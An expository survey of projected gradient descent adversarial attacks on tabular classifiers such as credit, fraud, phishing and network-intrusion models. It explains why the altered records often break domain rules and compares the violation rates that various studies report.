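# Projected gradient descent, domain constraints and feasibility checks: which adversarial examples could really occur

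## Adversarial examples, projected gradient descent and domain rules

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard algorithm for finding one. Most of the influential work on both used images. Applying PGD to loan records, network traffic or power-grid measurements causes difficulties because the numbers in an input have to agree with one another.

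Suppose a bank trains a credit model on the public loan records of Lending Club, an American lending company. The model predicts whether a borrower will repay from numbers such as the loan's amount, interest rate, term and monthly instalment. For one loan it correctly predicts default, but PGD then makes small changes to the amount, rate and instalment until the model predicts repayment. The attack has worked in the usual sense, since the record has hardly changed and the model is now wrong. But amount, rate and term together determine the instalment, and the altered instalment no longer matches them, so no lender could have issued that loan. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *FraudBench* that a system can reject such a record before it reaches the model. It is therefore unclear whether the record is still evidence that the model is unsafe.

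### How the attack works

PGD is a white-box attack. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, thought the assumption was more realistic than it looks, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack the substitute and try the results on the original.

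The attacker uses this knowledge to compute the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label, and the gradient of the loss. The gradient has one entry for each input feature, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that feature alone increased slightly. Ordinary training uses gradients to adjust the model, whereas an attack keeps the model fixed and changes the input in the direction that increases the loss.

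Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the usual yardstick. The attack starts at the original input, or at a random point near it, and repeats one update:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇loss) )

- x(t) is the input as it stands after t steps.
- ∇loss is the gradient of the loss at x(t), with respect to the input.
- sign turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, which keeps the direction and discards the size.
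- α is the step size, so every feature with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α.
- Π is the projection. If the step has carried the input further from the original than the perturbation budget ε allows, Π replaces it with the nearest point inside the budget.

Suppose an input has two features with values 0.50 and 0.20, the step size α is 0.04, and the limit ε on each feature's change is 0.10. If the loss rises with the first feature and falls with the second, three steps move them to 0.62 and 0.08. Each has moved by 0.12, which exceeds ε, so the projection Π moves them back to 0.60 and 0.10.

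The word "descent" is a little misleading, since the attack increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe it as gradient descent on the negative of the loss. Other accounts, including NIST's, describe it as minimising the loss, which fits an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer and therefore lowers the loss for that answer.

A single step of size ε gives an older attack, the fast gradient sign method. Taking many smaller steps makes the attack stronger, because it recomputes the gradient as the input moves. Mądry and colleagues also found evidence that PGD rarely misses points with much higher loss. They took several pictures from two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each picture. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying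 only on gradients would find points with much higher loss. That conjecture concerns the worst point within a given distance of the original picture, and does not address whether that point corresponds to anything in the world.

Three definitions of distance are common. The L0 distance is the number of features that differ between two inputs. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single feature. PGD normally uses L2 or L∞. The permitted region is a box under L∞, and Π clips each feature separately, as in the small case above. The region is a sphere under L2, and Π shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε. Researchers call both regions balls.

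Features in tabular data first need a common scale, or a change of one dollar would count as much as a change of one year. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) derived 47 features from the Lending Club records and rescaled each to run from 0 to 1. The L2 distance between two such records is at most √47, or about 6.86. The attacks in the paper had a budget of 0.2.

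The projection Π takes the proposed input, the original, the budget and a measure of distance, and guarantees only that the result is close to the original. It does not take into account what the features mean. Mądry and colleagues chose their permitted region for images, to capture whether two of them look alike. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) also uses the word "projection", but for moving adversarial examples back onto the set of inputs that obey a domain's rules, and a footnote distinguishes this from the projection in PGD to avoid confusion. Zeng and colleagues write the two as separate operators, one that brings an input back within the budget and one that makes it obey the rules again. Plain PGD has only the budget operator.

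### Feature space and problem space

PGD works on lists of numbers, but a real attacker has to work with loans, programs or packets. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains the real objects of a domain, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that the model takes in. A feature mapping, φ, turns an object z into the list x = φ(z). For a loan, φ turns an application and its terms into the 47 numbers. For an Android app, in the malware detector that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked, φ produces a long list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the app contains a particular permission, web address or component.

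Computing an object's feature list is easy, but PGD outputs a list, and the attacker must then find an object that matches it. In most domains φ has no inverse. Two different programs can have the same list, and some lists match no program. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. In their example, an attacker wants to switch on the single feature that records a certain API call, which is a call to a function that other software provides. To insert the call into a working app, the attacker must also supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on, and these additions switch on other features. The resulting app's list is near the intended one, and the unplanned features may help or spoil the evasion.

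Working directly on real objects avoids the problem, but it requires new tools for each domain and much more computation. Many researchers therefore stay in feature space and write domain constraints, which are conditions that a real object's numbers must satisfy. If the constraints are correct, every list that φ computes from a real object satisfies them.

### Four kinds of constraint

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort the constraints on tabular data into four kinds:

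- Immutability: the attacker cannot change the feature. In the Lending Club data, 19 of the 47 features are under the lender's control, and the borrower has no way to edit them.
- Boundaries: the feature has a lowest or a highest permitted value. The amount of a card transaction must be greater than zero.
- Types: the feature is continuous, a whole number or a category. Models usually receive a category as a "one-hot" block, with one column per option, a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in all the others. A payment card that is 0.6 Visa and 0.4 Mastercard breaks this rule.
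- Relationships: the values of several features must fit together. TCP and UDP are two protocols for sending data over a network, and only TCP traffic carries TCP flags, so a record of UDP traffic with such a flag describes something that the protocols do not permit.

The mix of constraints differs greatly between domains. For the Lending Club data, the 2021 study by Simonetto and colleagues lists 94 boundary conditions, two for each feature, and ten relationships, seven of them non-linear. For a network traffic dataset with 756 features, built to detect botnets (networks of hijacked computers), it lists 324 immutable features and 360 relationships. For a malware dataset with more than 24,000 features, it lists only seven relationships. One of them requires that the number of imported functions marked as present not exceed the file's total import count.

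Immutability differs from the other domain rules because checking it requires the original input. A single record is enough to check whether a card type is a proper category or an instalment fits its loan, but not whether a feature has changed. The constraint language that Simonetto and colleagues use therefore has a special symbol for a feature's original value. A lender who receives an application with a flattering credit history cannot tell from the application that the history is false, but if the lender gets the history directly from the credit bureau, the applicant cannot falsify it. So immutability describes what an attacker can change more than it describes genuine records. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues keep it apart from the other rules and treat feasibility and attacker capability as "separate axes".

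### Feasible, realisable and within reach

It follows that one can ask three different things about an altered input.

An input is feasible if it satisfies all the domain constraints that someone has written down. A program can check this, but the result depends on which constraints are listed, since adding more can exclude more inputs.

An input is realisable if some object that could exist would produce it. If the written rules are correct, every realisable input is feasible, but a feasible input may not be realisable, because a list of numbers can pass every rule and still correspond to no possible object. Pierazzi and colleagues note that some requirements on real objects may be impossible to enforce in feature space. For example, a modified piece of malware still has to run and do its damage. It should also look unremarkable to an analyst who opens it and survive automatic clean-up,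 such as the removal of unused code.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack with real objects can exist only if an attack exists in feature space under the feature-space constraints. A defender can therefore rule out real attacks from a given starting point by showing that no permitted change to the feature values fools the model. PGD cannot show this by itself, because it can fail to find an example that exists. A feature-space attack does not by itself guarantee that a real one exists. It does if, for every permitted change to the feature values, the attacker knows a way to alter the object that produces exactly that change. Pierazzi and colleagues describe this as the attacker's ideal scenario, and it is rare for software.

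An attacker may be unable to produce a record that is feasible and realisable. A loan record with a spotless repayment history is both, because many borrowers have one, but an applicant with a bad history cannot submit it if the lender gets its data from the credit bureau. The applicant can influence the amount, purpose, term and stated income.

Checking only whether adversarial examples obey the domain rules can overstate what an attacker is able to do. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network that detects fraud in online payments, restoring valid categories after every step. Over three runs, the attack found an average of 93.7 inputs that changed the prediction and obeyed the rules. When they also froze the features they judged to be outside a fraudster's control, the average fell to 4.3. The size of the drop depends on which features are frozen, and Zeng and colleagues call their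 own choice conservative.

### Why pictures rarely raise these questions

A digital picture is already a list of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel and colour, so feature space and problem space nearly coincide. An attacker who can submit an image file can set any pixel to any value without changing the others, and a slightly altered picture is still a picture. Pierazzi and colleagues describe this as the ideal scenario.

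Carlini and Wagner list two rules that pictures must follow. A pixel's brightness must stay within its range, and in a stored file it must be a whole number from 0 to 255. In the terms above, the first rule is a boundary and the second is a type. The attacker meets the first by clipping and the second by rounding. Rounding can slightly weaken an attack that makes very small changes. When it did, Carlini and Wagner restored the attack by adjusting one pixel value at a time, which worked in every case. This repair is easy because each rule concerns a single number, so correcting one pixel never makes another break a rule. No formula ties one pixel's brightness to its neighbour's in the way that a loan's terms determine its instalment.

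Attacking an image classifier is harder when the attacker can't edit the image file. To deceive a face-recognition camera or a car's sign detector, the attacker has to make a physical object, such as NIST's examples of printed spectacle frames and black and white stickers on road signs. The change must then work at different distances and angles and in different lighting, so whether the input is realisable becomes a serious question for images too.

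Sheatsley and colleagues argue that research on other kinds of data inherited from image work the assumption that an attacker can alter features arbitrarily and independently of one another. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) write in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that changes limited only by a distance frequently break the structure of tabular data, and that evaluations still count the resulting invalid examples when scoring a model. By contrast, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), a study of a family of classifiers that compare new inputs with stored examples, tests tabular data with an attack designed to keep its examples feasible, on the grounds that each column in a table has its own meaning.

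## Why gradient steps break domain rules

PGD breaks domain rules because it changes each feature without regard to how the others change. Each entry of the gradient describes a change to one feature alone, but the sign step changes all the features at once, except those the attacker has masked (frozen).

Many features depend on each other because of how engineers compute them. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) points out that threat detectors often use totals, averages and maxima computed from raw data. Suppose three network connections send 100, 200 and 600 bytes, and the model's inputs are a count of 3, a total of 900 and an average of 300. An attacker who opens a fourth connection changes the count and the total, and usually the average too. PGD might instead raise the average to 310 and lower the total to 890, but no three connections can have both that average and that total.

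The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) classed 13 of the 19 gradient-based attacks it counted on tabular data as adaptations of image attacks, which did not need to account for dependencies between features.

### The loan example worked through

For a loan with equal monthly payments, the instalment I follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the term T in months:

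I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months therefore has an instalment of $332.14. Suppose a model correctly predicts default for this loan, and the model's loss rises when the amount goes up and when the rate or the stated instalment goes down. The attacker has masked the term. After a few steps, PGD produces the record in the right-hand column.

| | Original loan | After PGD |
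|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10,000 | $10,500 |
| Monthly rate | 1.00% | 0.95% |
| Term | 36 months | 36 months |
| Stated instalment | $332.14 | $315.00 |
| Instalment from the formula | $332.14 | $345.75 |

No number has changed by much more than 5%, but the stated instalment is now $30.75 too low. The extra $500 adds about $16.60 to the correct instalment and the lower rate subtracts about $2.90, so the instalment should have risen by nearly $14. PGD lowered it by $17 because the gradient entry for the instalment depends only on how the model's output changes with that number.

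The projection Π doesn't correct the mismatch, since all three changes are within the budget. It can also make a valid record inconsistent. If the budget capped the instalment at $340, Π would cut the instalment on a consistent loan of $10,500 at 0.95% from $345.75 to $340. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) therefore defines a separate, optional "plausibility projector" for the domain rules, which it states in the features' original units.

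Masking can also break domain rules. If the attacker freezes the instalment, the rate and the term, any change to the amount breaks the formula that links all four.

### Categories and whole numbers

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a network traffic model that reads the protocol as three one-hot columns, for TCP, UDP and ICMP. A TCP record has the values 1, 0 and 0. Suppose PGD can change each column by up to 0.1, and the loss rises when the TCP column falls and the UDP column rises. The record becomes 0.9 TCP and 0.1 UDP. If the attack also pushes the ICMP column down, clipping to the permitted range returns it to 0. The values still sum to 1, but 0.9 and 0.1 are invalid because each entry must be 0 or 1. If the attack pushes ICMP up instead, the values become 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so the sum is also wrong, at 1.1.

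A real connection either uses TCP or doesn't, so a record with a TCP value of 0.9 is impossible. A neural network can still process this record because it multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a review of attacks on intrusion detectors, describes the same problem in the fast gradient sign method, which adds an amount such as 0.1 to features that can only be 0 or 1 and activates several mutually exclusive categories at once.

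Counts become fractional for the same reason. Suppose a credit record lists 12 open accounts, and the feature runs from 0 to 40 before rescaling. Increasing the rescaled feature by 0.01 adds 0.4 of an account, so the record now lists 12.4 accounts.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) shows both kinds of error in one phishing example. A yes-or-no feature for whether a web page uses a "mailto" link has the value 0.5. The same record gives the share of empty links as 100% and the share of links to other sites as 20%, which is impossible on a real page. Rounding would fix the mailto value but not the two percentages, since each is valid by itself.

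### Surfaces and regions

When the rate and term are fixed, valid loans form a straight line on a plot of instalment against amount, rising by 3.32 cents for every dollar borrowed. The budget allows any point in a rectangle around the original loan, and repeated sign steps in one direction move the loan to a corner of that rectangle. Suppose the amount can move by up to $500 either way and the instalment by up to $17.14. At the corner where the amount rises and the instalment falls, the instalment is almost $34 too low. Even at the corner where both rise, it is about 50 cents too high. A corner lies on the line only if the instalment limit divided by the amount limit equals the slope.

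If a record has d features, the records that satisfy one exact equation form a surface of d − 1 dimensions, and k independent equations normally leave d − k dimensions. Such a surface has no volume in the d-dimensional feature space, so a point picked at random near it will almost certainly not lie on it.

To see what a small step does, write the rule as g(x) = 0. For the loan, g is the stated instalment minus the instalment from the formula. If the attack changes the record by δ, then

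g(x + δ) ≈ ∇g · δ

where ∇g lists how fast g changes with each feature, and the dot means multiplying each feature's rate by its change and adding up the results. The record stays on the surface, to a first approximation, only if this sum is zero. Halving the step halves the error without removing it.

Versions of PGD for the L2 distance usually keep the size of the gradient's entries, but that wouldn't solve the problem. The training records all lie on the surface, so they don't determine how the model behaves away from it, and there is no reason to expect the gradient of the loss to run along it. The surface also curves, so an attacker who estimated the new instalment from the slopes at the original loan would get $345.88, which is still more than ten cents too high.

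After a gradient step, the features may still satisfy some equations by chance. Chernikova and Oprea give an example in which four features must sum to 1. The values 0.2, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.34 are feasible, but raising the first to 0.5 and the last to 0.4 brings the sum to 1.36. If all four features move by the same amount, the sum stays the same when two rise and two fall, which is the case in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of directions. *SoK* (2023), a survey of attacks on network intrusion detection, likewise predicts that attacks without constraints will mostly yield harmless or impossible traffic, with a few realistic examples "created by chance".

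Inequalities are much easier to keep. Zeng and colleagues require that a borrower's open accounts not exceed the total number of accounts. The records that satisfy this rule fill a region with volume, and most of them can change slightly without breaking it. A borrower with 12 open accounts out of 25 has a margin of 13, so a small step in any direction is safe. More generally, a rule may require that a weighted sum of features not exceed a limit. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attack can raise that sum by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the record's margin is larger than this, no permitted change can break the rule. The risk is greatest for records on the boundary. A borrower whose accounts are all open has no margin, so any step that raises the open accounts relative to the total breaks the rule.

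In practice, a program can't require an equation to hold exactly, because lenders round instalments to the nearest cent and computers round too. It has to allow a tolerance τ, which replaces g(x) = 0 with |g(x)| ≤ τ and thickens the surface into a layer with a little volume. A small step δ then remains valid as long as |∇g · δ| ≤ τ.

Suppose PGD reaches the altered loan in ten equal steps, each adding about $3 to the mismatch. A larger tolerance gives the attacker more room to change the record. The first step exceeds a tolerance of $1 and the second exceeds a tolerance of $5, but the finished record would pass with a tolerance of $31.

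The valid values of a categorical feature are isolated points. Changing TCP to UDP moves two columns by 1 each, a distance of 1 under L∞ and about 1.41 under L2, so an attack with a budget of 0.1 can't reach any valid protocol except the original. Sheatsley and colleagues found a similar pattern when they enforced rules learned from data at every step of an attack. In some cases, the rules confined the attack to small regions around the input, which the researchers called "archipelagos".

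### What should make violations more or less common

The number of exact equations matters more than the total number of rules. Each equation adds another sum that must equal zero, and one is enough to make nearly every step invalid. A hundred inequalities with wide margins may not rule out any change within the budget. In the 2021 study by Simonetto and colleagues, the botnet data had far more relationships between features than the loan data, yet plain PGD produced no feasible adversarial examples on either, regardless of the number of iterations.

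More steps should make little difference to an exact equation, because the first step usually breaks it. They matter for inequalities and for equations with a tolerance, where small errors add up as a feature keeps moving in one direction, until it reaches the limit set by the budget ε. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD on images, uses 20 steps, each a quarter of ε, so a feature that starts at its original value and keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit in four steps. After that, a larger ε should raise the violation rate more than extra steps would.

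How soon gradient steps break a rule also depends on the rule's form. Sheatsley and colleagues grouped continuous values into ranges before learning rules from them, so their rules permit ranges of values rather than exact ones. Their attack changed continuous features by 0.01 at each iteration, and a record could stay within a permitted range for several iterations. Violations of such rules should therefore build up gradually, whereas an exact instalment formula should be violated immediately.

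A random start should also raise the violation rate. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* shifts every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε before it computes any gradient. The same start on a loan record would almost certainly break the instalment formula before the first gradient step. When Simonetto and colleagues designed an evolutionary search for constrained data in 2021, they found it more effective to start from copies of the original record than from random ones, because the original already obeyed the rules. The gradient attack they published in 2024 uses both kinds of start. It repairs the record after each step, and the random start reduces the risk of getting stuck among invalid records.

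Rounding removes some violations and creates others. With a budget of 0.1, rounding turns 0.9 TCP back into TCP. The protocol is valid again, but the attack loses whatever the fractional change had gained. Once the budget exceeds 0.5, rounding can turn TCP into UDP. If the service is still SSH, a remote-login service that Grini and colleagues list under TCP only, the record breaks a rule linking protocol and service. Rounding can also leave a block with no category. For example, entries of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 all become 0. Rounding a count of 12.6 open accounts gives 13, which is invalid if the borrower has only 12 accounts in total.

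The measured share of invalid examples therefore depends on whether researchers round before they check. Grini and colleagues round the yes-or-no features first. Of the seven attacks they compared, Carlini and Wagner's, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model, produced the lowest share of invalid examples. Grini and colleagues attribute this to how closely its examples resemble valid records. Rounding probably helps too, since it erases small changes to yes-or-no features.

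### Why changing fewer features should help

An attack can't break a rule unless it changes at least one of the rule's features. Suppose a record has 47 features and one rule links four of them, as the instalment formula does. An attack that changes three features at random has a 76% chance of leaving all four unchanged. That chance falls to 37% when the attack changes ten features, and to zero when it changes every feature.

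PGD usually changes every feature it is free to change. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) instead picks one influential feature to change at each step. Sheatsley and colleagues combined the two into an attack that changes a single feature per step. After ten iterations, this attack broke their learned rules in at most 10% of cases, compared with nearly 60% for PGD.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar benefit outside feature space, using 11 real phishing sites. They tried to edit each page and its address by hand to match the feature values that an attack proposed. Limiting how many features the attack could change made some of its proposals feasible, even when it used no rules about how features relate. Adding such rules, extracted automatically from the data, brought no further improvement. These rules had missed subtle links between the different percentages of hyperlinks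 on a page.

The benefit is less certain when a rule links the influential features. A real attack favours influential features, and a credit model is likely to rely on the amount, the rate and the instalment. Changing just one of these breaks the formula that links them, because another feature would have to change to compensate. The 2021 study by Simonetto and colleagues included an attack on random forests (models made of many decision trees) that typically alters only a few features. This attack found examples that obeyed the rules and stayed within the budget for 84% of the phishing records and 79% of the botnet records, but for none of the loan or malware records.

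An attack that changes only a few features can still give them invalid fractional values. *SoK* marks JSMA as a method that could preserve the structure of network traffic and PGD as one that could not, whereas the 2021 review of intrusion detection lists JSMA among the attacks that produce invalid yes-or-no and category values. These judgements are compatible because an attack that leaves most features alone disturbs fewer relationships but can still set a yes-or-no feature to 0.1. Switching a one-hot category requires changing two columns together, so an attack that changes one column at a time has to pass through an invalid record.

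## How many adversarial examples break the rules

In most published results, between 60% and 100% of PGD examples are invalid. Two studies of the same network data report nearly the same maximum, 82% and 80.3%, although they checked different rules on different features.

### Two maxima from one network dataset

Sheatsley and colleagues ran PGD on two datasets. NSL-KDD, a subset of a network-intrusion collection from 1999, has about 126,000 training records and 22,500 test records of normal traffic and four kinds of attack. The other dataset describes 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing pages. Learning rules takes much longer with more features, so the researchers cut the network data from 41 features to 11, which lowered their model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. They used 10 of the 48 phishing features. An algorithm then learned 5,330 rules from the network records and 1,995 from the phishing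 records.

Each iteration of PGD could move a continuous feature by 0.01 of its range, so 35 iterations could move it about a third of the way across. Categorical features changed only in whole steps, so they never took fractional values. The researchers then calculated the percentage of all crafted examples, including those that failed to fool the model, that broke a rule. After more than 10 iterations, at least 60% of the examples were invalid on both datasets, and the highest rate was 82%. When the algorithm learned the rules from training records alone, only 1.7% of genuine network test records and 0.45% of genuine phishing test records broke one.

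Sheatsley and colleagues compared PGD with their own single-feature attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP). At each iteration, CSP calculates how strongly each feature affects the score of the class the attacker wants and the combined scores of the other classes. It rules out features that move both in the same direction, ranks the rest by the product of the two effects, and changes only the top one. After 10 iterations, CSP's violation rate was at most 10%, against nearly 60% for PGD. This is partly because the attacks were compared by number of iterations, and 10 iterations of CSP make ten small changes in total, while 10 iterations of PGD on 11 features can make 110.

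Grini and colleagues also used NSL-KDD, but altered only its malicious records. They attacked a neural network with three hidden layers, using PGD, the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method (a close relative of PGD), JSMA, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and two others called DeepFool and ZOO. Up to 80.3% of an attack's examples were invalid. The published filter for TCP traffic first converts the yes-or-no features and the protocol columns to whole numbers, and then keeps a record only if it passes four tests:

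- The TCP column is 1, and the UDP and ICMP columns are 0.
- Every yes-or-no feature is 0 or 1.
- At least one of the marked services is a service that runs over TCP.
- At least one of the marked connection flags is a flag that TCP permits.

None of these tests compares one continuous feature with another. Grini and colleagues name duration, byte counts and packet counts as features with numerical dependencies, but a record whose byte and packet counts contradict each other would still pass. The share of examples that no real traffic could produce may therefore be higher than 80.3%.

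With a small perturbation budget, the way values are converted to whole numbers could decide whether most TCP examples are valid. The paper's text describes rounding to the nearest whole number, but the algorithm uses the word "cast", and in many programming languages a cast drops the fraction. Rounding would restore a TCP value of 0.9 to 1, whereas dropping the fraction would turn it into 0, and the record would fail.

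When the researchers crafted examples against a convolutional network, a more complex type of model, four of the attacks, including PGD, produced only invalid examples, a higher rate than the study's headline figure.

### Phishing pages, bank clients and incomes

The best measurements outside network traffic come from Ben-Tov and colleagues. They used three datasets, each with 10 to 13 features: the phishing data that Sheatsley and colleagues used, bank client records labeled by whether the client bought a product, and personal records labeled by whether the person's income exceeded a threshold. They ran PGD on 1,000 test records at a time, with the same step size for every feature regardless of its scale, and stopped once the model gave a wrong answer, which it did every time.

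They then checked the examples against two sets of rules. The first consisted of denial constraints, which state that certain comparisons between two records can't all be true at once. Database software extracted 5,000 of these from each dataset, allowing each rule a few exceptions. The second set contained the same kind of learned rules that Sheatsley and colleagues used.

| Data | Genuine records that break the denial constraints | PGD examples that break the denial constraints | PGD examples that break the other learned rules |
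|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 4.6% | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| Bank clients | 11.7% | 95.1% | 45.7% |
| Incomes | 15.3% | 96.5% | 75.5% |

On the bank data, the share of adversarial examples judged invalid falls by more than half when a second set of rules replaces the denial constraints. Some of the drop may be due to the attack, since Ben-Tov and colleagues tuned PGD for the second comparison. But the second set of rules was also much weaker. To test both sets, the researchers took genuine bank records and broke one known rule in each, for example by adding a result from an earlier campaign to the record of a client the bank had never contacted. The denial constraints caught 75.1% of these errors and the second set caught 7.9%. A low violation rate can therefore mean that the rules miss most errors. A high rate needs some correction too, since 15.3% of the genuine income records break the denial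 constraints before any attack.

Even a repeat of the same experiment gave a different rate. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, 25% of the PGD examples in the original phishing experiment obeyed the rules. They had no public code to run, so they wrote their own version. It used the same data, type of attack and type of rule, but grouped continuous values by a different method, and only 2.8% of its examples obeyed the rules.

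Adversarial examples for financial data break the rules equally often. Zeng and colleagues ran a variant of PGD without enforcing the rules and found almost no feasible examples on three datasets. Every example passed on a fourth dataset, but its anonymised features had no written rules. For network traffic, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that 74% to 93% of altered flows broke formulas that every unaltered test flow satisfied.

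Many evaluations still don't measure validity. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of phishing and network intrusion classifiers, compares five attacks without enforcing any rules and acknowledges that some of the resulting records could not come from real traffic.

### How much of the attack survives

An invalid example may be close to a valid one that also fools the model. Sheatsley and colleagues looked for such valid examples by letting a solver change up to 20% of an invalid example's features (two features in either dataset) while keeping the rest fixed. On the phishing data, projecting the PGD examples onto the rules in this way restored 34% of the model's accuracy.

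That figure depends heavily on how the researchers counted failures. The solver found no valid version for about 40% of the PGD examples on the phishing data, and the researchers counted every such example as correctly classified. Counting them this way could account for the whole gain. Ben-Tov and colleagues quote the original result as 60% of PGD examples obeying the rules after projection, and 60% both obeying the rules and fooling the model. By those figures, every example the solver repaired still fooled the model. But with fewer iterations, Sheatsley and colleagues found that the model classified many of the repaired examples correctly.

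The solver could change only two features, so an attacker with more freedom might have repaired some of the remaining 40%. The solver repaired nearly all of CSP's examples, but Ben-Tov and colleagues report that only 60% of them then fooled the model. CSP's lower violation rate made its examples easier to repair but did not give it more valid successes than PGD.

Grini and colleagues discarded invalid examples without trying to repair them. They report that this filtering reduced the "severity" of most attacks by 52.49% to 99.84%. They use "severity" to mean how badly an attack harms a classifier. They give no formula for it, but the values look like percentages of misclassified examples.

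Their tests on other classifiers help clarify what severity means. For a support vector machine under PGD, severity fell from 53.80 to 1.70, which the researchers report as a reduction of 52.10%. That figure is the difference between the two values, so the headline range is probably in percentage points too. For a classifier that compares each record with its nearest neighbours, the severity of JSMA rose from 35.39 to 44.13 after filtering. Discarding examples can raise the success rate among those left but not the number of successes, so severity is probably a share of the remaining examples, unless the rounding step changed some predictions.

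If so, the examples that passed the filter rarely fooled the models. The rules may leave an attacker few options, or the filter may have kept mostly records that the attack had hardly changed. The second explanation fits the finding that, after filtering, PGD, DeepFool and the basic iterative method had exactly the same severity as one another on each of four classifiers. Three different attacks would be unlikely to match so closely unless the surviving records were much the same.

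### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

An average of these rates would have no clear meaning, because the studies differ in almost every choice that affects the result.

| Study | Rules | Categories | Continuous features | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheatsley and colleagues | Thousands, learned from data | Changed in whole steps during the attack | Grouped into permitted ranges | All crafted examples |
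| Grini and colleagues | A few, based on network protocols | Converted to whole numbers after the attack | No check of how they relate | Examples made from malicious records |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | 5,000 denial constraints per dataset | Plain PGD can make them fractional | Compared with values in real records | All attacked test records |

Both studies use NSL-KDD, but most of the rules in Grini and colleagues' filter can't apply to Sheatsley and colleagues' records. The filter depends on the protocol, the service and the connection flag, and only the flag is among the 11 features that Sheatsley and colleagues kept. The headline 82% is the highest rate PGD reached across datasets and numbers of iterations, and the headline 80.3% is the highest among seven attacks.

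Tolerance differs as well, since the ranges in Sheatsley and colleagues' rules permit small movements that an exact formula would reject.

A weak attack can look realistic if the feasible share is calculated over all the examples it produces, including those that don't fool the model. Zeng and colleagues also ran Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, against a neural network trained on loan records. About 39% of the records it produced were feasible, compared with 0.1% for the PGD variant. But the network performed almost as well on those feasible records as on unaltered ones, so the search had probably caused few extra errors on them. A study that counted only the examples that fooled the model would have reported a much lower feasible share.

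The 74% to 93% range for network flows comes from averaging over eight formulas. The share of flows that break at least one formula can be higher than the average but not lower. Suppose half the flows break one formula and half break another. If the same half breaks both, 50% of the flows are invalid, but if different halves break them, all of the flows are invalid.

Some researchers measure the size of violations instead of counting invalid examples. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) compares PGD with three constraint-aware attacks by adding up the squared violations of six rules. On this measure, one error of 10 units counts as much as a hundred errors of 1 unit. The best attack's violation was roughly a tenth of the next best's, but that ratio doesn't show how many of its examples would pass a strict check.

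### Which predicted causes hold up

Comparisons within a single study are more informative than comparisons across studies because the data and rules stay the same. They support most of the explanations for why PGD breaks rules, though some causes matter more than others.

PGD should break exact equations almost at once and rules that permit ranges more gradually, and the results broadly agree. Under Sheatsley and colleagues' ranges, the share of invalid examples kept growing after the tenth iteration. The formulas for network flows were already broken in 74% to 81% of cases at a budget of 0.05, which left limited room for that share to rise at larger budgets. Stopping early does not help much. In the botnet experiments of *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), PGD stopped as soon as it fooled the model, and still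 none of its examples obeyed the rules. The 2021 study by Simonetto and colleagues also found no feasible PGD examples.

Fractional categories and counts explain only part of the problem. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote a version of PGD that rounds whole-number features, selects exactly one option for each category and scales its steps to each feature's range. They also tested a variant that repeatedly freezes the feature contributing least to the attack. The table shows the share of examples that broke the denial constraints when neither version had access to those constraints.

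| Data | Plain PGD | Valid types and scaled steps | The same, with fewer features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 99.7% | 80.6% | 50.4% |
| Bank clients | 95.1% | 89.8% | 83.8% |
| Incomes | 96.5% | 83.3% | 79.2% |

More than 80% of the examples still broke a rule when every category and count had a valid form. The improvement over plain PGD isn't due to valid types alone, because the new version also limited each ordered feature to a thirtieth of its range. Similarly, Sheatsley and colleagues' PGD never produced a fractional category but still reached a violation rate of 82%. Most of the remaining violations must come from how the features relate to one another.

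Changing fewer features reduced violations on all three datasets, but by very different amounts. Among successful examples that obeyed the rules, the average number of altered features fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on the phishing data, from 6.2 to 2.9 on the bank data and from 4.4 to 2.3 on the income data. Despite these similar reductions, the share of invalid examples fell by 30 percentage points for phishing and by only 4 to 6 points for the other two. This may be because the rules for the bank and income data more often link the features that most influence the model.

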